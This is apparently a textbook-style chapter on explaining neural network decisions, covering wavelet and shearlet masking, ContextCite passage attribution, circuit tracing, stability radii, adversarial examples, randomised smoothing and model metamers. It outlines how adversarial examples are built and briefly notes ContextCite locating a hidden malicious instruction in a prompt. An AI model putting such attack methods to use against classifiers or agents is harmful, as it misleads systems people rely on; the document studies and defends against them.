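A wavelet transform describes an image using patterns of different sizes. The simplest version, the Haar transform, replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference, then does the same to the averages. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 8, 6, 3 and 3 has averages 7 and 3 and half-differences 1 and 0. The two averages have an average of 5 and a half-difference of 2. Inverting the transform recovers the row exactly from the coefficients 5, 2, 1 and 0. If we set the 1 to 0 before inverting, we get 7, 7, 3 and 3, which keeps the large step in brightness in the middle but loses the small one on the left.

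CartoonX, the method that Kolek and colleagues built on this idea, looks for the few coefficients that are enough to preserve a classifier's output:

1. Transform the image into wavelet coefficients h at five scales, with separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.
2. Give every coefficient a mask weight s between 0 and 1, starting at 1.
3. Blend the coefficients with random noise v to get s·h + (1 − s)·v, invert the transform, and run the classifier on the resulting image. The noise has the same mean and spread as the image's own coefficients at that scale.
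4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to minimise the rate-distortion objective, which adds the change in output to a penalty on the mask weights. The experiments used 2,000 such steps with 64 noisy images each.
5. Multiply the final mask by the coefficients of a grey-scale copy of the image and invert the transform.

The result is a simplified picture instead of a heatmap. A few coarse coefficients cover a large area, so keeping a smooth region adds little to the penalty, while keeping fine detail adds much more. Sharp detail therefore remains only where its benefit outweighed the added penalty, and a blurred region means that the classifier did not need the detail there. A pixel mask cannot show this difference, because it keeps or removes a pixel's coarse brightness and fine texture together. A black region is ambiguous, since it may have been black in the original.

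In a photograph labelled "basketball", CartoonX kept the player and the basket but blurred the crowd. The choice of units changed the explanation for a photograph of a snail. The pixel version of the method marked the inner shell and part of the head, whereas CartoonX kept the shell but not the head. Both explanations can be right, because different sets of features can each be sufficient for the same output.

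The most striking CartoonX pictures are of images that the network misclassified. The network had labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture he seems to be holding a baby. In another picture, a dog's head and the leopard-print armchair behind it together resemble a cat, and the network had labelled the image "Egyptian cat". These pictures suggest how the errors arose, but people who look for a baby after reading "diaper" may find one in any blurred shape. The optimisation shows only that the simplified picture is enough to produce the label, and does not establish that the network responded to anything like a baby in the original image.

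In a test on 100 random photographs, keeping the wavelet coefficients that CartoonX ranked highest and randomising the rest changed the network's output less than doing the same with other methods' rankings, at least when few coefficients were kept. The comparison counts one coefficient as one pixel, although one coarse coefficient can describe a large area. CartoonX is also slow, taking 45 seconds for an image on which Integrated Gradients took half a second.

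### Shearlets and invented edges

Wavelets describe long edges inefficiently, because each edge needs many coefficients. Shearlets are elongated patterns at many angles, so fewer of them can trace an edge. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, use them in a method called ShearletX. It follows the same sequence of transform, mask and inversion, but it adds a penalty on the brightness left in the final picture:

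maximise E[p(masked and noisy image)] − λ1 Σ|mi| − λ2 Σ|brightness of pixel j after masking|

Here p is the probability of the class and m is the mask on the shearlet coefficients. The last term removes blurry areas that CartoonX left in its pictures even when they were unnecessary for the classification. Adding this term to CartoonX without switching to shearlets made its pictures much clearer, so the change of units accounts for only part of the improvement.

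ShearletX can separate overlapping patterns. In one photograph, it kept a harp and removed the child playing it, which suggests that the network could recognise the instrument without a player. Earlier pixel masks could not do this because researchers had forced them to be smooth.

They had a good reason for doing so. The border of a mask can add edges that were not in the photograph, and a classifier may respond to them. In one of the ShearletX experiments, an unconstrained pixel mask on a photograph of a barn drew an artificial barn in this way. Kolek and colleagues measure the problem with a hallucination score:

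hallucination score = edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image / edge pixels in the image

Masking shearlet coefficients provably cannot create new edges in a continuous image. An edge shows up as coefficients that shrink slowly as the scale gets finer. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a bounded number, so it can make the coefficients shrink faster but not more slowly. A similar result holds for wavelets.

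But a digital image has a finest scale, so the proof does not carry over. The Haar transform gives a simple counterexample. A row of pixels with values 6, 4, 4 and 2 has coefficients 4, 1, 1 and 1. If a mask removes the two finest coefficients, the row becomes 5, 5, 3 and 3, which has a step in the middle that the original did not. CartoonX pictures made with Haar wavelets consisted of large square blocks.

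The smoother patterns used in ShearletX did much better on 500 photographs. Its hallucination scores were moderately higher than those of smooth pixel masks, which were close to zero, and far below the worst scores of unconstrained masks. But the unconstrained masks scored best on one measure of how much class probability an explanation kept relative to the image information it used. A mask that creates its own evidence can preserve the output while using very little image information, so preserving the output is not enough to recommend an explanation.

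### What the scale of detail reveals

Other methods can also use wavelet coefficients as their units. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto et al., 2024) computes gradients and Integrated Gradients with respect to the coefficients. For a plain gradient, this only re-expresses the score's slopes with respect to the pixels. Suppose brightening the first of two neighbouring pixels raises the score at a rate of 1 and brightening the second lowers it at the same rate. A saliency map marks both pixels equally. In Haar units, the average has a slope of 0 and the half-difference has a slope of 2, which shows directly that the network responds to the contrast between the pixels.

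Adding up relevance by scale over 1,000 ImageNet photographs showed that a standard network relied more on fine scales than networks trained to resist adversarial examples did. Researchers had already found this pattern by filtering frequencies out of images, so the agreement is a useful check on the method.

Kasmi and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients on pixels and on wavelet coefficients. They restored features in order of relevance, where a higher class probability is better, and removed them in the same order, where a lower one is better. With pixels, both summary scores were 0.113. With wavelet coefficients, they were 0.447 for restoring and 0.049 for removing. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, since one coarse coefficient can restore a blurred version of a large area. For sound recordings, wavelet coefficients did better when features were restored (0.436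 against 0.267) but worse when they were removed (0.260 against 0.047).

### Passages of a prompt

A user who asks a language model about a long article seldom wants a score for every token, which may be only a fragment of a word. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask which parts of the supplied text led the model to make a given statement. These parts, which they call sources, can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or words. They mostly use sentences.

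ContextCite draws random subsets of the sentences, deletes the others, and records the probability p that the model would still generate the original statement. It then fits a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w1v1 + … + wdvd

Here vi is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weights w are the attributions. The method resembles LIME, except that it samples every subset with equal probability and weights them all equally. It uses a logarithm because a linear model can output values outside the range 0 to 1, where probabilities must lie.

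ContextCite scored the 98 sentences of an article about the weather in Antarctica using only 32 altered versions of the text. Ordinary regression cannot determine a unique set of 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses the lasso, which penalizes large weights and sets most of them to 0. This works if only a few sentences matter, and in this example only two did. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

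Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Even with only 32 altered texts, its scores matched or beat those based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. When the text contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

These attributions identify what caused a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should still mark that sentence, although it would be a poor citation. ContextCite can also have trouble with sentences that depend on each other. Deleting "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" leaves "She" in "She moved to Paris in 1891" without a referent, so the second sentence's relevance depends on whether the first is present.

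Later methods mainly reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the method of removing one source at a time, partly by scoring large passages first and then looking inside the most relevant ones, and partly by using a smaller model in place of the original. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the results of such removals to learn how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads, then uses the weighted attention to predict the effects of removing passages from new texts.

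### Features inside the network

Attribution graphs use units that the model itself computes. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, March 2025) presents the method on an 18-layer language model. It focuses on the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. Their individual neurons are poor units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The method therefore trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Substituting the transcoder for the perceptrons gives a replacement model.

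The substitution is imperfect, so the graph for a prompt contains error nodes as well as features, input tokens and possible output tokens. An error node holds the difference between a layer's real output and the features' reconstruction of it. Adding these differences back makes the replacement model match the original on that prompt, but the differences themselves have no interpretation. If much of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the graph leaves much of the answer unexplained.

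The method also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt. The remaining steps between features are then linear, so the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

A complete graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes that have little influence on the output, counting both direct and indirect effects. Suppose seven features carry 40%, 25%, 15%, 8%, 5%, 4% and 3% of the influence. A threshold of 80% keeps the first three. Using the pruned graph as an explanation assumes that the other four can be ignored, although together they carry a fifth of the influence. A higher threshold makes this assumption safer but makes the graph harder to read because more nodes remain.

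The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers need to check it against the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, treats graphs as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. If a graph suggests that a model names the capital of Texas through a "Texas" feature, a researcher can suppress that feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes. A change supports the claim that the feature mattered. To test the claim that the pruned features are irrelevant, the researcher would have to alter them together and see whether the answer stays the same.

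The software package *circuit-tracer* lets others build such graphs and set features to chosen values. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. An important gap in the original graphs was that they froze attention patterns, so they could not show why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs. An attention score comes from multiplying information at two positions, so the natural unit for explaining it is a pair of features.

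As of January 2026, researchers still had no standard way to validate the circuits they found. Pruning can also keep parts of the network that serve a different skill from the one under study.

### Merging and splitting units

Interactions make rankings depend on the units. Suppose a network scores how favourable a review is, and the review contains the words "not", "bad" and "fun". With the other words removed, "not" scores 0, "bad" scores −2 and "not bad" scores 0.5. The word "fun" always adds 0.8. The Shapley values are:

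| Units | Relevance, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| "not", "bad", "fun" | "not" 1.25, "fun" 0.8, "bad" −0.75 |
| "not bad", "fun" | "fun" 0.8, "not bad" 0.5 |

Merging "not" and "bad" into one unit moves "fun" from second place to first, although the network and the review are the same. Removing one unit at a time produces the same reversal. This happens because "not" gets credit for cancelling the negative effect of "bad", and the merged phrase hides both effects. An explainer could report the interaction between the two words separately. It is 0.5 − 0 − (−2) = 2.5, which is larger than any value in the table.

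Splitting one unit can change the relevance of another. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the label "dog". If each dog is one region, each gets a relevance of 1/2. If we divide the second dog into a head and a body, and either part is also enough for the label, all three regions get 1/3. The split alone has lowered the first dog's relevance and given the second dog twice as much in total.

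If two sentences in a paragraph state the same fact, removing them one at a time makes neither seem relevant, although deleting the whole paragraph may change the answer completely. Conversely, if one sentence supports the answer and another counts equally against it, the paragraph can have little net effect, and searching only the most relevant paragraphs will then miss both sentences.

This also affects learned features. If the transcoder had divided the 40% feature in the pruning example into ten features of 4% each, the 25% feature would have ranked first, and a threshold of 80% would have kept eleven features instead of three.

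Experiments on musical recordings show how much the choice of units can change the question an explanation answers. Kolek and colleagues masked individual frequencies in one guitar note and found that the classifier relied on those between 30 and 60 hertz. They also masked the entire magnitude spectrum, which records how strong each frequency is, or the entire phase spectrum, which records how the waves line up. Averaged over all guitar notes, magnitude got an importance of 0.0 and phase 0.999. For strings, magnitude got 1.0 and phase 0.0. The guitar results are not directly comparable, because one concerns a single note and the other a whole class, but neither kind of masking could have produced the other's result.

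### Does the network favour certain units?

The case for privileged units starts from the network's structure, which can determine what the units are. The example network uses x1 and x2 only through their sum. At (0.3, 0.3, 0), where the score is 0.6, fixing either x1 or x2 alone leaves the score free to vary, but fixing x1 + x2 is sufficient. If we describe the input by x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and x3, only x1 + x2 matters.

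ReLU units also make particular coordinates inside a network special. Between two purely linear steps, we could rotate the internal coordinates and undo the rotation at the next step without changing any output. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so with a ReLU between the steps, we can in general only reorder or rescale the coordinates if we want to keep the outputs the same. Successful interventions strengthen the case that a network uses a feature, because changing an unused feature should have no systematic effect on its answers.

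Networks with different internal units can also compute the same function. The example network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which equals x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at every input. At (1, 1, 0), the ReLU unit outputs 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. An explanation of the function should not depend on this difference, but an explanation of how a particular network computes the function should.

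ReLU neurons are mathematically special units of a network, but they aren't always easy to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Learned features can replace neurons as the units, but they depend on the tool used to find them. A coarse "scientist" feature and a finer Einstein feature can both pass an intervention test, since suppressing either could change an answer about Einstein.

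Some units are therefore wrong for a given output because they merge inputs that the network scores differently, but the network does not determine a single correct set among the rest. In the example network, x1 + x2 and the pair (x1, x2) both determine the score, and the better choice depends on whether the reader wants to know what the network computes or which input to change.

Some researchers avoid the problem by training transformers in which most of the weights are zero. These models have circuits that are easier to read, but the restriction makes them less capable. This approach also does not explain the dense networks already in use.

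## Stability of the output under perturbation

Calling some of an explanation's units irrelevant implies that changing them would not change the output, whatever those units are. We can test this without a heatmap by perturbing the input (changing it by a limited amount) and checking whether the output changes. An output is stable if it stays the same or nearly the same under a stated set of changes.

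### Measuring stability

Suppose the example network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), answers "yes" when its score is at least 1/2 and "no" otherwise. In the worst-case sense, the stability of an answer is a radius:

r(x) = the largest r for which every input closer to x than r gets the same answer as x

The radius depends on how we measure distance. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one component, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

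At (1, 1, 0), the answer changes when x1 + x2 falls below 1/2, so the sum must fall by 1.5. Under both norms, the shortest way is to lower each of the two inputs by 0.75. The radius is therefore 0.75 in the maximum norm and √(0.75² + 0.75²) ≈ 1.06 in the Euclidean norm. The radius depends only on the direction in which the answer is easiest to change, so it does not show that the third input could change by a million without any effect.

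Average-case stability is the probability that the answer stays the same under random changes to the input. If we add independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to each input, x1 + x2 falls below 1/2 about 1.7% of the time, so the average-case stability is about 98.3%.

The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the score can change anywhere. It is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y), for all x and y

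For the example network and Euclidean distance, L is √2. The score at (1, 1, 0) is 1/2 above the threshold, so the answer cannot change within a distance of (1/2)/√2 ≈ 0.35. This is only a third of the true radius, because the calculation uses the steepest slope from the start, whereas the score is flat for the first 0.71 units of the shortest path to a different answer.

The gap can be very large in a deep network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The bounds for the eight main layers were between 2.75 and 11, and multiplying them gives a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network. This bound allows the final outputs to move by about 3,100 when one colour value in one pixel changes by a single step out of 255. They point out that a large bound does not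 prove that any such change exists, although a small one would rule it out.

### Why random tests miss the worst case

Features that are irrelevant on average may still matter in the worst case, because a δ-relevant set allows rare exceptions. If only one of the 1,048,576 settings of 20 free binary inputs changes the output, a researcher who tried 1,000 random settings would miss it 99.9% of the time. Someone who wanted to change the output might find that setting quickly by following the network's gradients.

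The same gap appears when every input changes slightly. Suppose a linear score has d components, each with a weight of w or −w, and every component changes by ε, up or down. If every change lowers the score, the score falls by dwε. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about √d × wε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components, so the worst change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. Real networks are not linear, but if a network is nearly linear around a photograph, its output can be very stable under random noise even though a small, deliberately chosen change would easily make it wrong.

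### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues discovered that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. They started from a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label. To do this, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error on the wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

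"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports that, for every image tried and every network studied, a change that was hard to see could make the network misclassify the image. AlexNet, for example, labelled a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich". Over 64 photographs, the average distortion (the root mean square of the changes to the pixel values) was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

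Their tests on handwritten digits compare random and worst-case changes. One small network with two hidden layers misclassified every training digit after adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058. Considerably larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the digits. Anyone who tested this network only with noise would have concluded that detail at this scale did not matter.

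Adversarial examples also carry over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digits. Changes made to fool the first network, when scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, fooled the second 43% of the time, whereas noise of the same size gave an error rate of 2.7%. This was surprising because accidents of training should have given each network different weaknesses. They speculated that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare pockets that are yet close to almost every ordinary image, but said they did not understand how often such pockets occur.

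### Patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a different explanation, in which networks respond to faint patterns because the patterns help to predict the right answer. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature φ useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y φ(x)] > 0

A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed change δ to each input:

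E[min over δ of y φ(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint stripe pattern brightens certain pixels by 0.01 in every photograph of a cat and darkens them by 0.01 in every photograph of a dog. The pattern predicts the label perfectly, but anyone who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the pattern regardless of how easily it can be reversed.

To test this explanation, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

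1. Take a photograph and choose a new label for it.
2. Alter the photograph very slightly, until an ordinary trained network gives it the new label.
3. Store the altered photograph under the new label, so that a picture of a dog may now count as a "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
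|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who studied these pictures would learn nothing useful, or would learn to call dogs cats. The new networks still did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

The last row, where every dog becomes a "cat", is the most convincing because the visible evidence consistently points to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on it would fail on ordinary photographs. When the new label is random, the alteration might add a little visible evidence for that label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that found a small effect of this kind. The experiment also avoids a problem with Carter and colleagues' retraining test for overinterpretation, where the choice of pixels could give away the class of the test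 images. The test images here were unaltered, so the patterns that the new network learned must also occur in ordinary photographs.

This does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed some that do not exploit predictive patterns. The patterns may also make more sense to people than they first appear to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are small parts of meaningful patterns and seem meaningless only when isolated. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people asked to guess the label a computer would give an adversarial image did better than chance on most of the images tested.

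For an explainer, whether the network uses the patterns matters more than whether they are meaningful. Describing a photograph by everything a person can see in it is a coarse-graining, and an adversarial example shows that it is not exact. The original and the altered photograph have the same description but different outputs, so the detail it leaves out is not conditionally irrelevant. Ilyas and colleagues go further, arguing that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on patterns that people cannot recognise. They add that methods that make explanations look cleaner may do so by hiding what the network uses.

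### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is the standard defence. During training, a program repeatedly searches for changes to images that make the network misclassify them, and the network learns to label the altered images correctly. Researchers then measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated limit. This figure can only overstate worst-case stability, because a better attack might succeed where the first one failed.

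Reported robustness has often been much too high. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that when more than 50 defended models were re-tested with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, most of the earlier figures proved to be over ten percentage points too high. AutoAttack is now the usual test, and the RobustBench leaderboard collects its results. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard, tested with changes of up to 8/255 in each component, and 30 ImageNet models, tested with changes of up to 4/255. The newest CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, so the list provides little evidence about progress since then.

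Robust accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation limit rises. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small, 18-layer network under four increasing limits. With standard adversarial training, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.95%, 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48%, the last barely better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 23.78% to 4.13%. Larger networks with more training data can do better.

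Resistance to one kind of change does not ensure resistance to another. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Accuracy under the worst attack for each model was below that of random guessing. A claim that detail is irrelevant within some limit therefore has to specify the kind of change as well as its size.

Multimodal models, which process images together with text, also have this problem. *Auto-ART* cites a study of agents built on such models that found systematic weaknesses in how they connect words to parts of an image and in how they use tools. It gives no figure comparable to the RobustBench scores. Such a figure would also be harder to define, because an agent produces a sequence of words and actions, and the definition would have to specify which differences between two sequences count as a change of output.

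### Randomised smoothing

A failed attack doesn't rule out that another attack would succeed, whereas a certificate proves that the output stays the same under every change within a limit. The exact methods used to verify sufficient sets become very slow as networks grow, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtained certificates at ImageNet scale by certifying a smoothed version of a large classifier instead of the classifier itself.

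Let c be any classifier, and define a smoothed classifier g that returns the class c would give most often if we added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every component of the input. Suppose c returns the top class with probability at least pA and any other class with probability at most pB. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean radius of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

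Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof for two classes asks how quickly the top class could lose its majority as the input moves. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all classifiers that give the top class with probability pA before the move, the one that loses it fastest has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. Even in that case, the probability of the top class is still

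Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ)

which stays above 1/2 as long as |δ| is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). Because some classifier really behaves like this, no larger radius can follow from the two probabilities alone.

The example network has such a boundary, the line x1 + x2 = 1/2. With σ = 0.5, its answer at (1, 1, 0) stays the same under the noise with probability 0.983, and the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.12 ≈ 1.06. This is the true radius, three times the Lipschitz guarantee. Smoothing doesn't change this network's answers, and Cohen and colleagues prove the same for all linear classifiers.

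For a real network, nobody can compute the probabilities exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common class.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and compute a lower bound on that class's probability, with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a single graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but with σ = 0.25 the classifier then abstained on 12% of photographs. The network also has to train on noisy images, since it would otherwise classify the noisy copies badly, and accuracy falls as the noise increases:

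| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Share correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A radius of 0.64 also allows only tiny changes when they are spread across the whole image. One component alone could change by 163 of 255 brightness steps, but if all 150,528 components changed equally, each could change by less than half a step. Assuming AlexNet's photographs had the same number of components, the "ostrich" alterations had a Euclidean size of about 2.5.

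Unlike most heatmaps, this guarantee covers the combined effect of all small changes, including the worst. But it applies to g, so it does not carry over to an explanation of the original classifier. It also covers the wrong set of changes to support a heatmap. A heatmap that marks the animal implies that the background could change a great deal without affecting the output, as long as the animal stays fixed. The guarantee covers only small changes, and makes no distinction between the animal and the background.

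### Outputs that stay fixed when they should change

Greater stability is not always better, since a classifier that answers "yes" to everything has an infinite radius. If the correct answer in the example depended on x3, it would be a fault that x3 has no effect on the network's output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this fault excessive invariance. Their adversarial examples change the correct answer without changing the network's output, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples.

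To find different images that produce the same output, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that loses no information, so it can run backwards from its final numbers to the image. On ImageNet, the first 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, which alone determine the predicted class. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first, and almost any visible content could be paired with almost any set of scores in this way.

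The network's design is unusual, but its error rate of 29.5% was close to those of standard classifiers such as VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). The researchers also produced approximate versions of the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting one image until its scores matched another's. They attribute the fault partly to the usual training objective, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once it has enough to predict the label.

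In a second experiment, each image of a handwritten digit contained an extra pixel whose position revealed which digit it was. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors while the pixel was present. Without the pixel, it got 73.8% of the digits wrong, although the digits themselves were unchanged. When a background texture was the clue instead, the error rate was 87.8% on test images that paired textures with digits at random.

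Jacobsen and colleagues changed the training objective to penalize class information in the numbers that the network does not use for classification. In networks of the same invertible design, this cut the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% for the missing pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% for the shuffled textures. Both error rates are still very high for a task as easy as reading digits.

Explanations of the network that relied on the added pixel are hard to judge by eye. A faithful heatmap would mark one pixel at the edge and leave the digit blank. It would look broken, even though the digit had become nearly irrelevant to the network given that pixel. Under excessive invariance, a claim that a feature is irrelevant is true of the network, which is alarming because the feature matters to the task. Ordinary adversarial examples make such a claim false of the network, even when it is true of the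 task.

### Metamers

Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if an observer cannot tell them apart, as when two mixtures of light produce the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They adjusted white noise until the activity it produced at a chosen stage of a network matched the activity produced by a natural image. They kept the result only if the match was far better than for random pairs of images and the network gave both images the same label. About twenty people per experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

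For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised fewer metamers as the matched stage got later. At the latest stages, their performance was close to chance (one in 16), and many of the images looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when listeners had to pick the right word from 793. Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely less on texture solved the problem.

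These images show how large a network's cells are. A photograph of a dog and a picture that looks like noise can lie in the same cell at a late stage, so their differences do not affect the rest of the computation. But the search returns only one of the many images in a cell, which also contains the photograph, and a network may never receive such noise in use. The experiment therefore shows that the network can produce its output without the dog's visible shape, but not that it ignores the shape in ordinary photographs, where the shape occurs together with the patterns the network needs.

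Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks respond to. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, followed up this idea by matching one image to several networks in turn. They then tested whether about 25 other networks could recognise the resulting images. For late stages, accuracy averaged 0.42, compared with less than 0.2 in most earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable images, but groups of ordinary transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks recognised poorly. Because only networks were tested, the figures do not show how well people would recognise the images.

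Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, reversed the procedure and measured which image changes people fail to notice. They altered photographs along directions taken from an early, a middle and a late layer of a network, and adapted the size of each change to the participant's answers. In each trial, a participant briefly saw the original and the altered version, then a repeat of one of them, and said which it was. People were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer features than to those based on late-layer features. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matched human vision less well in its early processing. This seems to conflict with Feather and colleagues' finding that the mismatch was largest at late stages, but Feather and colleagues tested whether people could name an object in an image the network treated as equivalent to the original, while Kamao and colleagues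 tested whether people could see any difference at all.

### Gradients of robust networks

Adversarial training changes how explanations look. Ilyas and colleagues cite Tsipras and others, who observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. Similarly, Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

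Ilyas and colleagues explain the gradients in a simple setting with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The best ordinary classifier is linear, and its slope for each component grows with the difference between the class averages and shrinks with the variance within a class. If the averages differ equally in two components but the variances are 1 and 0.01, the second slope is 100 times the first. Training against worst-case changes makes the classifier behave as if both variances were larger. If it added 1 to each, the second slope would be only about twice the first, and the gradient would point much more nearly from one class average to the other. In an image classifier, a person could recognise a change in that direction as one class turning into the other.

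In this setting, each gradient describes its own classifier exactly. The ordinary classifier relies mainly on the second component, so a gradient that showed both components as equally important would be wrong. Adversarial training made the gradient more meaningful by changing the classifier, not by making the explanation more accurate. The robust network's gradient therefore doesn't show which features the ordinary network relies on.

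There is some evidence that adversarial training also makes gradients reflect the network more accurately. Adversarially trained networks passed Shah and colleagues' retraining test on all four datasets, whereas ordinary networks mostly failed it. But this evidence is indirect, because both that test and Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-removal test can give a map a high score for reflecting the data rather than the network.

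We also can't use robustness to measure how meaningful a network's internal patterns will look. Across 25 adversarially trained vision networks, Feather and colleagues found only a weak correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers (0.31, not statistically significant). The correlation was 0.73 in a group that included networks with and without adversarial training, but this came mostly from the difference between those two types.

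The gradient can fail to identify the relevant inputs even when the output is stable. At (1, 1, 0), the example network's answer stays the same if each input changes by less than 0.75, but the gradient is zero for all three inputs because of saturation.

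## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Whether that zero gradient is unfaithful depends on what someone uses it to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines an attribution's faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful only if its relevance scores predict the effects of those interventions to within ξ and training has prepared the model for the altered inputs.

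We can apply the first condition to the example network at (1, 1, 0). We turn the gradient into a prediction by multiplying each slope by the change in its input. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0, 0) gives x1 and x2 a half each, and we can turn these shares into a prediction by subtracting each one in proportion to how far its input moves towards the baseline.

| Change to the input | Actual change in score | Prediction from the gradient | Prediction from Integrated Gradients |
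|---|---|---|---|
| lower x1 and x2 by 0.1 each | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| set x1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| set x1 and x2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

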